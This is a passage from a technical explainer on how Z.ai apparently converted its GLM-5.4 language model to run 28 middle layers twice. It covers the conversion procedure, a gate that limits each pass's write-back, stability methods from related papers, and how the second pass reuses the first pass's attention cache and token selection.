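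That comparison leaves out the cost of Llama's original training. Meta made the model by cutting down a larger one and training the result on 9 trillion tokens, with help from two bigger models. So the experiment can't show that converting is cheaper than looping from the start if a developer has to pay for everything. The comparison is the right one for a company that already has the base model, as Z.ai did.

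### How a conversion works

The procedure that McLeish and colleagues used is the most fully documented one, and it went as follows:

1. They took a finished model and divided its layers into entry layers, a repeated block and exit layers. The shortened TinyLlama kept about 73 percent of its parameters, not counting the vocabulary.
2. They added a small adapter at the start of the block. On each pass it combines the output of the entry layers with the output of the previous pass, as in Huginn.
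3. They kept Huginn's random number of passes and its limit on how far back to trace the error.
4. They raised the average number of passes gradually, up to 32. Early in training the extra passes cost a lot and bring little, so this saved computation without hurting the result.
5. They first trained on general text, as a "healing" period to repair the damage from removing layers, and only then on mathematics.

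The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also mattered. With AdamW, a common choice, the looped model's error rose sharply in one run until the numbers became unusable. With Muon, a newer optimizer, training was stable and reached a lower error. For the original TinyLlama without a loop, the two optimizers hardly differed. Z.ai already used Muon to train GLM-5, so it may have avoided this problem without having to switch optimizers.

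The team converted three models of about a billion parameters each, from the TinyLlama, OLMo and Llama families. The looped versions all did better on mathematics problems than their parents, even though the parents had more parameters and were trained further with the same amount of computation. This is the best published support for Z.ai's approach, because the extra training alone cannot explain the gain. But the comparison matched computation only during training. At 32 passes, the shortened TinyLlama does 264 layer runs per token, twelve times as many as the original. The models were also much smaller than GLM-5.4 and trained on texts of only 1,024 tokens.

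In the earlier paper *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* (2024), Bae and colleagues used loops for a different goal, to make a model smaller. Their converted models kept the original's depth by running a shorter set of layers two or three times. One set of weights replaced two or three different ones, and quality fell. To recover it, they added low-rank adapters, small additional matrices that adjust the shared weights, and trained the converted model to imitate a stronger one. McLeish and colleagues report that more repetitions made these models worse.

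The conversion is easier for GLM-5.4 than for those models because it keeps all 78 layers and runs 28 of them twice. But two layers now receive unfamiliar input. If F is the repeated block and h is the hidden state after layer 26, layer 55 used to receive F(h) and now receives F(F(h)). Layer 27 used to receive only h, and now also receives F(h) on the second pass.

According to *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), the two central concerns of any conversion are preserving what the original model could do and making the block's output resemble the input the block was trained on. Z.ai ran into the second problem when the size of the hidden state grew from pass to pass, and it added the gate to control the growth.

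### Continued training or reinforcement learning

Press accounts differ on when Z.ai added the loop. The Japanese news site Gigazine says it was during reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Maier and Le Fil IA both write that Z.ai converted the base model through continued training, and TMTPost also says the finished base model was converted. These accounts all draw on Z.ai's launch post, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources, but Maier follows the post closely and in detail.

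Continued training is also much more plausible technically. When a model trains on text, every token provides an error to learn from. In the reasoning stage of GLM-5's reinforcement learning, each attempt at a problem was graded only as pass or fail. A model whose middle layers had just started receiving input unlike what they were trained on would fail nearly every problem and have almost nothing to learn from.

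*GLM-5* reports that performance dropped drastically after only a few steps of reinforcement learning when the indexer picked its top tokens with some faster methods, which could give slightly different selections for the same input. Z.ai switched to a slower but consistent method and kept the indexer's weights fixed throughout the stage. After that, it would be surprising if the company had introduced 28 extra layer runs during reinforcement learning. Gigazine's version may be a mix-up, because the later reinforcement learning presumably ran with the loop already in place.

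Z.ai had changed a trained model in this way before. It added sparse attention to GLM-5 after most of the base model's training, with a warm-up of 1,000 steps (about 2.8 billion tokens) followed by 20 billion tokens of adaptation. That is less than 0.1% of the model's training data. The new version scored higher than the old one on two of four long-text tests, the same on one and lower on one.

The loop probably took more training than that, because it changes what the layers compute, not just which tokens they read. Z.ai has not said how many tokens it used for the flagship. It reports that its 30B trial used about 10 percent more total training computation than the unlooped version. If both versions trained on the same data and the trial model repeated a similar share of its layers, the loop was active for roughly 28 percent of the training. If the extra computation went into additional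 data instead, that data was about 7 percent of the original amount.

### From 1B to 750B

According to Maier, Z.ai tested the loop on models of 1, 4, 30 and 750 billion parameters. Starting small is normal practice, since a mistake at 1 billion parameters costs little. The first two steps increased model size by factors of 4 and 7.5, but the last increased it by a factor of 25. Z.ai has published scores only for the 30B model, so the public results can't show whether the benefit grew or shrank with model size.

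TMTPost calls GLM-5.4 the first proof that the approach is feasible at 750 billion parameters. That is fair if "feasible" means that Z.ai could train the model and offer it to paying customers. Only a comparison with an unlooped version would show whether the second pass makes a model of this size much better.

### Two passes now, a variable number later

With k passes through the block, GLM-5.4 would do 50 + 28k layer runs per token. Two passes make 106. Three would make 134, or 72 percent more than the base model, and four would make 162, slightly more than double the base model's total. Z.ai has not published results for other numbers of passes, so its reasons for stopping at two can only be inferred. An obvious one is the extra computation. Nanbeige's developers also found two to be the best trade-off, and a third pass would move the hidden state further from what the original layers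 had learned to process.

Z.ai's planned move to a variable number of passes could reduce computation while improving the model's output. Suppose 70 percent of tokens needed one pass, 20 percent two and 10 percent four. The average would be 1.5 passes, or 92 layer runs per token instead of 106, and the hardest tokens would get four passes instead of the current two.

To do this, Z.ai would have to train the model to give usable output after different numbers of passes, for example by drawing the number at random during training, as in Huginn and the conversions by McLeish and colleagues. It would also need a way to identify hard tokens before doing the computation on them, such as the router in Mixture-of-Recursions. Maier reports that GLM-5.4's gate already lets the first pass write more on harder tokens, which suggests that the hidden state contains a usable signal of difficulty.

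Maier also sees variable passes as a test of whether Z.ai can control the model's "marathon thinking". More computation on a hard token might reduce the amount of reasoning the model writes out. But the number of passes is set for each token, and marathon thinking extends over thousands of tokens, so the model can still keep rechecking its reasoning however many passes each token gets.

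## The gate that limits what each pass writes back

Maier reports that when the second pass overwrote the hidden state, the activations (the numbers inside the network) grew from pass to pass, and the later layers received inputs unlike any from training. To address this, Z.ai used a gate that scales down what each pass adds.

### Why a second pass enlarges the hidden state

It may seem odd that overwriting a vector makes it grow. The cause is the residual connection, which leaves the block's input inside its output. If h is the hidden state after layer 26 and u(h) is the sum of everything the 28 layers add, then

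block(h) = h + u(h)

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers instead of 6,144. It starts as (3, 4), which has length 5, and each pass adds (3, 1). After one pass it is (6, 5), with length 7.8, and after two it is (9, 6), with length 10.8. Layer 55 learned to work with vectors like the first result but now receives the second, which is 38 percent longer and points in a slightly different direction.

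The extra length would give all 24 final layers less influence on the result than they had in the base model. Layers usually rescale their input to a standard length before they compute anything, a step called normalization, but they add their updates to the original, unscaled vector. An update of length 2 is about a quarter of the length of a vector of length 7.8 and less than a fifth of the length of one of length 10.8.

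Layers can write a larger update on the second pass than on the first. *SMELT* (2026), a study of looped mixture-of-experts models, found that the same layers wrote more on their second pass, and that both attention and the experts contributed to the increase.

With many passes, growth in the hidden state can ruin training. *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 2,000 training steps of small six-layer models with 6, 9 and 12 passes. The 9-pass model had a higher error than the 6-pass model for most of that time. The 12-pass model stopped improving early, while its hidden state kept growing. All of these models used normalization in every layer, so normalization alone did not prevent the problem. The training signal also swung sharply early on, possibly because every pass contributes to adjusting the same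 weights.

GLM-5.4 makes only two passes, far fewer than the models that collapsed. But its layers had already finished their original training, so even moderate growth could push their inputs outside the range they were trained on.

### How the gate works

TMTPost calls the mechanism the "Damp Gate" and gives its Chinese name as 门控渐进写回, roughly "gated gradual write-back". It has a separate value for each token and each pass. The detailed accounts of Z.ai's launch post give no formula, so the one below is a reconstruction, the simplest that fits their descriptions:

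new h = h + g × (block(h) − h)

The difference in brackets is the pass's update, u(h), and g is a number between 0 and 1. With the same two-number example, one pass gives these results:

| Gate g | New hidden state | Length | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 5.0 | The pass writes nothing |
| 0.3 | (3.9, 4.3) | 5.8 | The pass writes 30 percent of its update |
| 1 | (6, 5) | 7.8 | The pass writes its full update, as in the base model |

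A gate near 0 does not save any computation, because the model has to run all 28 layers before it can discard their update.

Since the gate's value varies from token to token, the model presumably computes it from the hidden state, perhaps with a small learned unit like the one that produces Graves's halting values. The accounts don't specify whether g is a single number or a separate one for each entry of the vector, or whether it acts once at the end of a pass or inside every layer. In either case, the gate would add very little to the model's size. For example, a unit with one output for every repeated layer and pass would need about 340,000 weights, in a model with 750 billion.

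### What the gate learned to do

Maier reports that Z.ai found that, after training, the first pass writes only part of its update and the second writes all of it, with the first pass writing more on harder tokens. If the gate is 0.3 on the first pass and 1 on the second, the hidden state in the example ends as (6.9, 5.3), with length 8.7. That is 11 percent longer than after a single ungated pass, instead of 38 percent.

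This pattern suits the trained layers on both sides of the loop. Layer 27 learned to process the output of layer 26, and because the first pass changes the hidden state only a little, layer 27 receives a similar input on the second pass. Layer 55 learned to process a hidden state that contains one full update from the block, which the second pass provides. If the first gate were exactly 0 and the second exactly 1, GLM-5.4 would compute the same thing as a model without the loop. The learned values therefore suggest that continued training kept the model fairly close to its starting point.

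Z.ai interprets the first pass as building context. TMTPost goes further, saying that the first pass sets up a framework and the second refines and corrects it. This is plausible because the second pass reuses keys and values from the first, so the first pass can supply context even when it writes little into the hidden state. But a gate value only measures how much a pass writes, and training could also have kept the first pass's writes small just because larger ones disturb the layers that follow.

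The gate mainly limits what the first pass writes back. TMTPost says it stops the second pass from erasing the first pass's work, but that is hard to reconcile with a second gate that is fully open. In the reconstructed formula, even a full second write adds to the first without erasing it.

Z.ai could test its interpretation by setting the first gate to 0 in the trained model and measuring which abilities get worse. If performance dropped most on problems that depend on information spread across a long text, that would support the idea of building context.

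The larger first write on harder tokens is more informative because it shows that the gate responds to the token instead of applying a fixed limit. It does not show that the larger write improves the prediction, and the accounts do not explain how Z.ai measured difficulty.

### UpLoop: damping the later passes instead

Another converted model uses its gates the other way round. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UpLoop*, started from Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and made most of its layers run three times. Each layer repeats on its own before the next one starts, so no output of a late layer returns to an earlier one. The first run is exactly the original computation. Only the later runs have gates, with the formula

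g = σ(8θ)

where θ is a learned number and σ is the same function as in Graves's halting rule. Every gate starts at 0.3. There is a separate gate for each entry of the hidden state, for each layer and later run, and for attention and the feed-forward part. In total that is about 300,000 numbers. Unlike GLM-5.4's gate, these stay the same for every token once training ends.

The team compared versions on 20 tests, after training on about 13 billion tokens:

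| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No loop | 51.90 |
| Three runs, no gate | 54.60 |
| Two runs, gated | 55.56 |
| Three runs, gated | 58.07 |
| Four runs, gated | 58.70 |

The two versions with three runs do almost the same amount of computation, so the difference of about 3.5 points between them is good evidence that a gate helps a converted model. Without the gate, the model even scored below the unlooped model on one programming test, HumanEval+. The comparison with the unlooped model is less controlled, since that model did less computation per token. In a further experiment on a small mixture-of-experts model, the average score on 17 tests rose from 50.98 to 55.01, which makes the result a little more relevant to GLM-5.4.

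In the trained UpLoop model, the later runs write only 14 to 21 percent as much as the first, so looped models don't always make a small write first and a full write second. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) likewise leaves the first pass ungated and applies gates to the later ones. Both orders keep one full update and make the others small, which may matter more than which comes first.

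Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the benefit. Take two hidden states that differ slightly, and let L measure how strongly a layer's update reacts to such a difference. One run multiplies the difference by at most

1 + αL

where α is the largest gate value, or 1 without a gate. If L is 1 and α is 0.3, a gated run can enlarge a small error by at most 30 percent, whereas an ungated run could double it. This is an upper limit, and real errors may grow much less. It does explain why small writes make a loop easier to train.

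A small gate can make a pass nearly useless without reducing the computation it takes. UpLoop's training penalizes any pass that doesn't predict better than the one before. Looping also increases the memory needed for training, which in the four-pass version rose from about 40 gigabytes per processor with one pass to more than 90 with four.

### Parcae: a limit on what carries over

A gate controls what a pass adds. The most thorough study of stability in loops, by Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, limits what carries over from the previous pass. It deals with models that, like Huginn, feed the output e of the entry layers into the loop again on every pass. The team writes one pass as

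new h = A·h + B·e + R(h, e)

The matrix A determines how much of the old hidden state carries over, B determines how much of e the loop adds, and R is everything the attention and feed-forward parts contribute.

Without R, this is a standard problem in control theory. Suppose A is a single number and e is 0. If A is 1.1, the hidden state is about twice as large after 8 passes and 21 times as large after 32, while if A is 0.9, it shrinks towards zero. For a full matrix, the equivalent number is the spectral radius, the factor by which each multiplication stretches a vector in the long run. It has to stay below 1. Looped models that add e to the hidden state have a spectral radius of exactly 1. Huginn combines h and e through a learned matrix, and nothing in its design keeps the spectral radius below 1.

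Prairie and colleagues build the limit into the formula. Each entry of the hidden state gets its own factor:

a = exp(−Δ · exp(v))

Here v is a learned number and Δ is a learned step size. Since exp(v) is positive for any v, the factor lies between 0 and 1 as long as Δ is positive. For example, if v is 0 and Δ is 0.1, the factor is about 0.90.

To test this, the team trained models at five learning rates, which set how much the weights change in each training step. The plain looped model trained successfully only at the lowest rate. With Huginn's extra normalization, it trained successfully at the two lowest, and Parcae did so at all five. The plain models' failed runs were the ones whose spectral radius had reached 1 or more. This is strong evidence that the carried-over state was a major cause of the failures, at least in this type of loop.

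Parcae also lowered perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, by up to 6.3 percent compared with earlier looped models that had the same number of parameters and the same data. A 1.3-billion-parameter version with eight passes scored 28.4 on Core, a composite of about twenty tests, while an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters and the same data scored 25.5. The 770-million-parameter version scored 25.1, almost matching the ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model.

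That last result resembles Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.4, but the smaller looped model used roughly twice as much computation per token as the larger ordinary one, judging by the number of layer runs. Parcae ran the middle third of its layers eight times, which makes about 3.3 times as many layer runs as in an ordinary model of the same depth.

The team also compared looped and unlooped Parcae models of the same size, trained with the same amount of computation. At 370 million parameters, the unlooped model scored higher with the smallest training budget (16.8 to 15.2), and the looped model scored higher with the largest (20.1 to 18.1). The comparison did not include a larger unlooped model.

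The limit on A guarantees stability only for the carried-over part of the hidden state, so e and R can still destabilize the loop. The first 1.3-billion-parameter model trained smoothly for about 150,000 steps before its hidden state exploded. The team traced the cause to a single entry layer, whose output had become enormous and entered the loop through B·e. Normalizing e solved the problem.

Parcae's limit would also be awkward to add to GLM-5.4. The trained layers depend on the hidden state from layers 1 to 26, but each pass would shrink it. The model would have to restore that information through e, an input GLM-5.4 appears to lack. Prairie and colleagues trained their models with the loop from the start, so their results do not show whether an already trained model could adapt.

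### Simpler remedies and their limits

Normalizing the hidden state after every update, as Huginn does, takes little extra computation. In the notation of *ARLoop* (2026), with f for the work of one layer part, the rule is

new h = Norm(h + f(Norm(h)))

It controls the vector's length, but it failed at the three highest learning rates in the Parcae experiments. In a converted model, it would also change the balance between old and new information at every layer, because the original layers added their updates to a vector that could grow.

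ARLoop also describes DeepLoop, which multiplies the old hidden state by a constant before each addition and starts training with some weights scaled down. The scaling factor for those weights is (8LR)^(−1/2) for L layers and R passes, or about 0.047 for 28 layers and two passes. Because this scaling applies only at the start of training, it is of little use for a model that is already trained.

In SMELT's models, each pass through the loop writes a fixed share of its update, 1/r for r passes. With two passes, each writes half, so the result in the two-number example is (6, 5), the same as after one full pass. Using a fixed share adds almost no computation, but the share can't be raised for a hard token or for one of the passes.

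Fu and colleagues use the attention query to carry information between passes. From the second pass on, every layer computes its query from the previous pass's final hidden state, while the keys and values come from the current pass. Attention produces a weighted average of the values, so a very large hidden state cannot enter the sum directly. The method adds no parameters, and training was stable with 12 passes. But it gives attention a different input than ordinary training did, which could seriously disrupt a model like GLM-5. The tested models were also small and trained with the loop from the start.

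*Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) starts from pretrained models. Each layer in the loop computes a weighted mix of the entry layers' output and the outputs of earlier parts of the loop, including those from previous passes. This lets a layer recover information that a later pass has changed. But the number of outputs to store and compare grows with every pass, and layers may learn to skip the intermediate passes altogether.

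### What more passes would require of the gate

If the reconstructed formula is right, GLM-5.4's gate slows the hidden state's growth without capping it. Each pass keeps the old hidden state in full and adds something to it, which in Parcae's terms puts A exactly on the border between stable and unstable. The growth is manageable with two passes when one of them adds little.

The hidden state could grow too long if Z.ai introduces a variable number of passes. If a token in the example made four passes, with a gate of 0.3 on the first and 1 on the rest, its hidden state would reach a length of 14.8, nearly twice what layer 55 learned to process. The model could avoid this by saving the full write for the last pass, but a rule that decides after each pass whether to continue would identify the last pass too late to set its gate. Z.ai could instead follow UpLoop and make the first write the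 full one, or train the gates to divide a limited total among however many passes a token receives.

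## Attention and memory in the second pass

On both passes, attention in the 28 repeated layers reads the keys and values of earlier tokens. Storing a separate set for the second pass would greatly increase the memory needed for long texts, so in GLM-5.4 the second pass mostly reads the keys and values that the first pass stored.

### Why a plain loop needs a second cache

A layer computes a token's key and value by multiplying its hidden state h by two learned matrices:

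key = h · W₁

value = h · W₂

Both passes use the same matrices, but the first pass changes h, so layer 30 produces one key and value for "bank" on the first pass and different ones on the second. In a plain loop, a later token attends to the first set on its first pass and the second set on its second, so the model has to keep both.

If each loop stores its own keys and values, the cache grows with effective depth, while the weights do not. A model that runs 24 layers four times stores as many keys and values as an ordinary 96-layer model. Much of that storage may be redundant. In *Looped Latent Attention*, O'Neill and Reid (2026) found that a token's keys and values change from loop to loop in only a few directions, which makes them easy to compress.

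### The cost at a million tokens

The GLM-5 family already compresses its cache with multi-latent attention, in which each layer stores one vector per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. *GLM-5* reports that this vector contains 576 numbers, compared with 2,048 for the more common method that Z.ai also tested. The model with the shorter vector scored worse at first, but Z.ai closed the gap by changing how the Muon optimizer handles the attention matrices.

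At two bytes per number, a layer needs 576 × 2 = 1,152 bytes for each token. If GLM-5.4 keeps these dimensions, one conversation needs the following amounts of memory:

| What the model stores | At 200,000 tokens | At 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One cache for all 78 layers | 18 GB | 90 GB |
| A full second cache for the 28 repeated layers | 6.5 GB | 32 GB |
| A 128-token window for those 28 layers | 4 MB | 4 MB |

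These figures exclude the indexer's keys, which are smaller, and they halve if the service stores one byte per number. With 2,048 numbers per layer, the first entry for a million tokens would be about 320 GB.

All users share one copy of the weights, but every conversation needs its own cache. If a group of eight processors has 1,130 GB of memory and the weights take up 750 GB, the remaining 380 GB can hold four caches of a million tokens each at 90 GB per cache, but only three at 122 GB. Sparse attention does not shrink the cache, because it reads few entries for each new token but the next token may need different ones, so the model has to keep them all.

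Memory also affects speed, because a service that runs out of space has to delete caches and compute them again. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (Fu, 2026) reports that sharing one cache between passes raised throughput by up to 23.6 percent in simulations of long texts on hardware with little memory. Sharing also cut the 90th-percentile wait for the first token by up to 83.6 percent.

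### How GLM-5.4 handles the second pass

Take layer 30 and a token that has 500,000 others before it. Based on Maier's account of Z.ai's launch post, the process goes like this:

1. On the first pass, the layer computes the token's compressed entry and adds it to the main cache.
2. The indexer's selection determines which earlier tokens the layer will read.
3. Attention reads the selected entries. The token continues to layer 54 and returns to layer 27.
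4. When the token reaches layer 30 again, the layer computes a new query from the changed hidden state.
5. It compares this query with the entries it selected on the first pass, and also with second-pass entries for the most recent tokens. In Z.ai's diagram, this window is 128 tokens long.
6. It adds the current token's second-pass entry to the window. Once the window is full, the oldest entry drops out.

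The second pass can still get new information from old entries because its query is different. It can give a high weight to a token that the first pass gave almost no weight, as long as that token is in the selection.

The accounts of the launch post do not explain how the layer combines the two sets of entries. It could put them all into one weighted average, or compute two averages, one for each set, and mix them with another gate, and there are published designs for both approaches.

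### What the second pass cannot read

For tokens more than 128 places back, the second pass can read only the entries that the first pass left. If a program defines a variable early on and the second pass works out that it holds a price in cents, a token 50,000 places later cannot read that result during its own second pass. Some of the information can travel through the window, moving up to about 128 tokens per layer, or roughly 3,600 tokens over 28 layers, but it may weaken at every step.

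Layers 55 to 78 run after the loop and keep their own full caches, computed from hidden states that have been through both passes. The later token can attend to the refined version of the variable there. The design therefore removes long-distance exchange between second passes, but these 24 layers can still use the results at any distance.

Reading first-pass entries may even help a converted model. The repeated layers learned to attend to keys and values computed from the output of layer 26, and the first pass still produces such entries. A full second cache would have filled half of the loop's memory with entries unlike any from the original training.

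The design also suits Z.ai's plan for a variable number of passes. Every token makes a first pass, so every token has an entry in the main cache, even if it leaves the loop early. Only the short window would have gaps. Each additional pass would need another 4 MB for its window, whereas a plain loop would need another 32 GB per pass at a million tokens.

### How the indexer picks tokens

Z.ai took its sparse attention from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The indexer is a simplified form of attention whose only output is a list of tokens. It computes 32 short queries for the current token, each with a weight w, and compares them with one short key k for each earlier token:

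score = w₁ · max(0, q₁ · k) + … + w₃₂ · max(0, q₃₂ · k)

The max function turns negative matches into zeros, so a bad match on one query cannot cancel a good match on another. The layer then reads the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is about 0.2 percent of a million-token text.

The indexer has to learn which tokens the main attention would weight most. *GLM-5* describes a trial on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash. Z.ai first trained only the indexer and kept all other weights fixed. On a test with 128,000-token texts, the score fell from 79.2 with full attention to 71.4. After Z.ai trained the model and indexer together on 150 billion tokens, the sparse version scored only 0.35 points below full attention. An indexer that uses little compute can therefore find nearly all the tokens that matter, once the model has adapted to it.

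Fixed windows did worse, even with further training. Z.ai took the GLM-9B versions with 4,096-token windows in half their layers and trained them on another 190 billion tokens. On the same kind of test, the version with the best choice of windowed layers then scored 69.6, and the version with a window in every second layer scored 44.9. Both were still below the original model's 75.3. These results are a good reason not to give the second pass only a window.

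### Why the second pass can reuse the selection

On very long texts, scoring every earlier token takes up the largest share of the computation. At a million tokens, one indexer in the original GLM-5 does about 4.1 billion multiplications for each new token, roughly eight times as many as the rest of its layer. Running the indexer again in all 28 repeated layers would add 115 billion multiplications, while the rest of the second pass takes about 14 billion.

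Z.ai had already reduced this computation before it introduced the loop. According to *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, GLM-5.2 uses IndexShare, in which four neighboring layers share one indexer. Z.ai says this cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a million tokens, which is plausible because the figures above give a factor of about 3. Even with IndexShare, selecting again on the second pass would take about 29 billion multiplications, twice as many as the rest of that pass.

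GLM-5.4 therefore reuses the first pass's selection in the second pass. Maier reports that, according to Z.ai, this performs almost the same as selecting again. That makes sense because the gate keeps the first pass's changes small, so the indexer would probably choose many of the same tokens again. With IndexShare, one selection also works for several layers in a row, even though the hidden state changes between them.

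Reusing the first pass's selection could hurt when that pass reveals that a different part of the text is relevant. In a large program, a function may call another function whose definition is 400,000 tokens away. If the layer did not select that definition on the first pass, it cannot fetch it on the second. Other layers, including those after the loop, make their own selections, so the model has more chances to find it. Any harm would most likely appear on problems that require several such lookups in a row, but Z.ai published its comparison without scores.

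Earlier looped models had also used sparse attention. *LT2* (2026) describes some that mix DeepSeek's sparse attention with layers that compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory. These models averaged 59.3 percent, matching an ordinary looped transformer. A version with a few full-attention layers in place of the sparse ones reached 61.4 percent.

### Parallel Loop Transformer

GLM-5.4's cache closely resembles one that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published a year earlier. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling*, kept the first loop's cache for the whole text and let all later loops read it. Each later loop also has its own window of 64 tokens. The layer computes two attention results and mixes them with a gate g between 0 and 1:

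result = g × (result from the window) + (1 − g) × (result from the shared cache)

The other half of the design makes the loops run at the same time. Normally, a token's second loop waits for its first. Wu and colleagues instead start the second loop from the token's embedding plus the first loop's output for the previous token, which is already finished. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that a token's second loop then builds on its neighbor's hidden state instead of its own.

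Running both loops together saves time because a processor generating text for a few users spends most of its time loading weights from memory. Once it has loaded a layer's weights, it can apply them to two vectors almost as quickly as to one.

Wu and colleagues added the parts one by one to a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion parameters, 680 million of them active. They trained each version on 150 billion tokens and measured speed with four texts at a time:

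| Version | Average of ten tests | Time per token | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 34.7 | 4.8 ms | 280 MB |
| Two loops, one after the other | 39.7 | 9.4 ms | 560 MB |
| Two loops in parallel | 39.6 | 5.9 ms | 560 MB |
| The same with a shared cache | 36.2 | 4.8 ms | 280 MB |
| The same with a shared cache and window | 39.7 | 4.9 ms | 284 MB |
| Three loops, all parts | 40.8 | 5.0 ms | 287 MB |

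Sharing the cache without a window lost 3.4 of the 4.9 points gained from the parallel loops. Adding the window recovered those 3.4 points and used 4 MB of memory. A smaller experiment on a model without experts showed the same pattern, but with a drop of only 0.9 points. When processing 64 texts at a time, the complete two-loop version was only 4 percent slower than the model without a loop.

The team also compared a looped model with 40 billion parameters and two loops to an ordinary model with 60 billion parameters. The looped model averaged 62.6 points against 62.1 and generated text about 30 percent faster. But it scored 5.1 points lower on a mathematics test and 4.2 points lower on a set of hard reasoning tasks, where one would expect extra computation to help most. Building on the neighbor's hidden state may weaken step-by-step reasoning, but the experiment cannot show whether that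 is the cause.

GLM-5.4 appears to use only the memory half of this design. Its second pass refines the token's own hidden state, so it cannot start until the first pass finishes. Running the passes in parallel would be faster, but layer 27 would receive a mixture of two tokens' states, which would make the conversion harder.

### A test of sharing on its own

Parallel Loop Transformer changes several things at once. A study from Cornell University and IBM isolates the memory and is the closest published match to GLM-5.4's second pass. Monea, Ramji and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers*, ran the loops one after another, let the later ones read the first loop's cache, and gave each of them a 64-token window. One weighted average covers both sets of entries, with no gate. For L layers, R loops, a text of T tokens and a window of w tokens,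 the numbers of stored entries are

plain loop: L × R × T

shared cache: L × (T + (R − 1) × w)

With five loops and 4,096 tokens, the shared version uses 4.7 times less memory. The saving grows as the text gets longer, because the window stays the same size.

The team expected to pay for this in quality, but quality improved. These are the results for their largest models, which have about 1 billion parameters, with two loops:

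| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Average of five tests | Cache compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 11.35 | 62.5% | 1.00 |
| Plain loop | 11.20 | 64.2% | 2.00 |
| Parallel Loop Transformer | 10.95 | 64.8% | 1.02 |
| Shared cache, loops in sequence | 10.75 | 66.3% | 1.02 |

With more loops the advantage grew. The plain loop stopped improving after three, while the shared version improved up to five.

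Monea and colleagues traced part of the benefit to training. When later loops read the first loop's cache entries, the error signal reaches the first loop without passing through the loops in between. The first loop can then learn what is worth storing. When the team blocked this direct path, the model still read the shared cache but lost much of the benefit.

The window made little difference. The shared version beat the plain loop at every window size, even when later loops kept no entries for earlier tokens. A difference in setup may explain the apparent conflict with the ByteDance result, since the ByteDance version without a window also had no second-loop entry for the current token, whereas Monea and colleagues always kept that one. In their models, the final loop gave 73 to 80 percent of its attention to the shared cache. So Z.ai's 128-token window is probably a precaution that adds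 little overhead, and most of the useful memory is in the first pass's entries.

The study supports Z.ai's choice, with some reservations. The team trained its models with shared memory from the start, on texts 250 times shorter than GLM-5.4's limit, and the layers read the whole shared cache instead of a selection. The plain loop was also somewhat unstable, which may have made sharing look better than it is. Some normalizations made the plain loop more robust, but none of those versions performed as well as the shared one.

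### Mixture-of-Loops Transformer

In GLM-5.4, the hidden state carries most of the work from one pass to the next. A design that appeared in the same month goes further and can drop this connection. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, a project by ByteDance and two universities, ask what one loop should hand to the next, and propose three answers:

- MoLT-R passes on the hidden state, as GLM-5.4 does. Each layer can also read the keys and values that all layers produced for the same token in the previous loop.
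- MoLT-KV starts every loop again from the token's embedding. Only keys and values pass between loops, and a token reads them only for the tokens before it.
- U-MoLT loops the first half of the stack in the manner of MoLT-KV. The second half runs once and makes the prediction.

MoLT-KV and U-MoLT can generate text without looping. A new token does not depend on its own result from a previous loop, so it goes through the stack once and reads the entries that earlier tokens stored when they finished. It then adds its own entry for later tokens. The computation still gets deeper as the text grows, because each token builds on the finished results of earlier ones. For distant tokens, the new token therefore reads entries from their last run, whereas GLM-5.4's second pass reads entries from the first pass.

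The three versions differ only slightly in small models of about 113 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens. The team measured a prediction error of 3.284 for MoLT-R, 3.302 for MoLT-KV and 3.279 for U-MoLT, compared with 3.318 without a loop and 3.299 with two plain loops. MoLT-KV needs each layer to read the current token's keys and values from the same loop. Without them, its error was 3.322, slightly worse than with no loop.

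In longer training runs of 400 billion tokens, U-MoLT averaged higher than ordinary models on ten tests, by 2.5 points at 700 million parameters and by 2.1 points for a mixture of experts with 3 billion. 박정환 (2026) points out in *MoLT(Mixture-of-Loops Transformer)*, a review for the Korean PyTorch community, that the looped models used about twice as much training computation, so these gains do not show that the design beats a bigger ordinary model.

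The speed result is just as limited. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens and 64 further steps, U-MoLT took 997 milliseconds and the ordinary model took 1,001. Both had only about 113 million parameters. 박정환 adds that the paper does not give the processor, the batch size, or any speeds for the larger models. The paper also does not report how well those larger models write when each token goes through the stack only once.

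In an experiment closer to Z.ai's situation, Zhu and colleagues converted a trained model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and continued its training on 100 billion tokens. The converted model predicted text better than an unconverted one trained on the same additional data in all 11 areas tested. A trained model can therefore adapt to a large change in what its loops exchange, at least if it has under a billion parameters.

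### Other compromises, and the question of credit

The designs differ mainly in which version of a distant token the later loop can read:

| Design | Distant tokens | Recent tokens | Runs through the looped layers for each new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | From the same loop | From the same loop | Two, in sequence |
| Parallel Loop Transformer | From the first loop | Also from a 64-token window | Two, at the same time |
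| Monea and colleagues | From the first loop | Also from a 64-token window | Two, in sequence |
| MoLT-KV | From each token's finished output | The same | One |
| GLM-5.4 | From the first pass, selected tokens only | Also from a 128-token window | Two, in sequence |

Several other methods keep some information from later loops. Fu's BeNice! method trains the loops' hidden states to converge, then shares the *last* loop's cache with the first. *Memory-Efficient Looped Transformer* keeps one cache per layer and updates it as the loops proceed. *Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models* (2026) stores a compressed entry for each past token, which every loop can read, and keeps exact keys and values only for recent tokens. Any of these might give GLM-5.4's second pass more up-to-date information about distant tokens, but the trained layers would have to adapt more than they do to read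 the first pass's entries.

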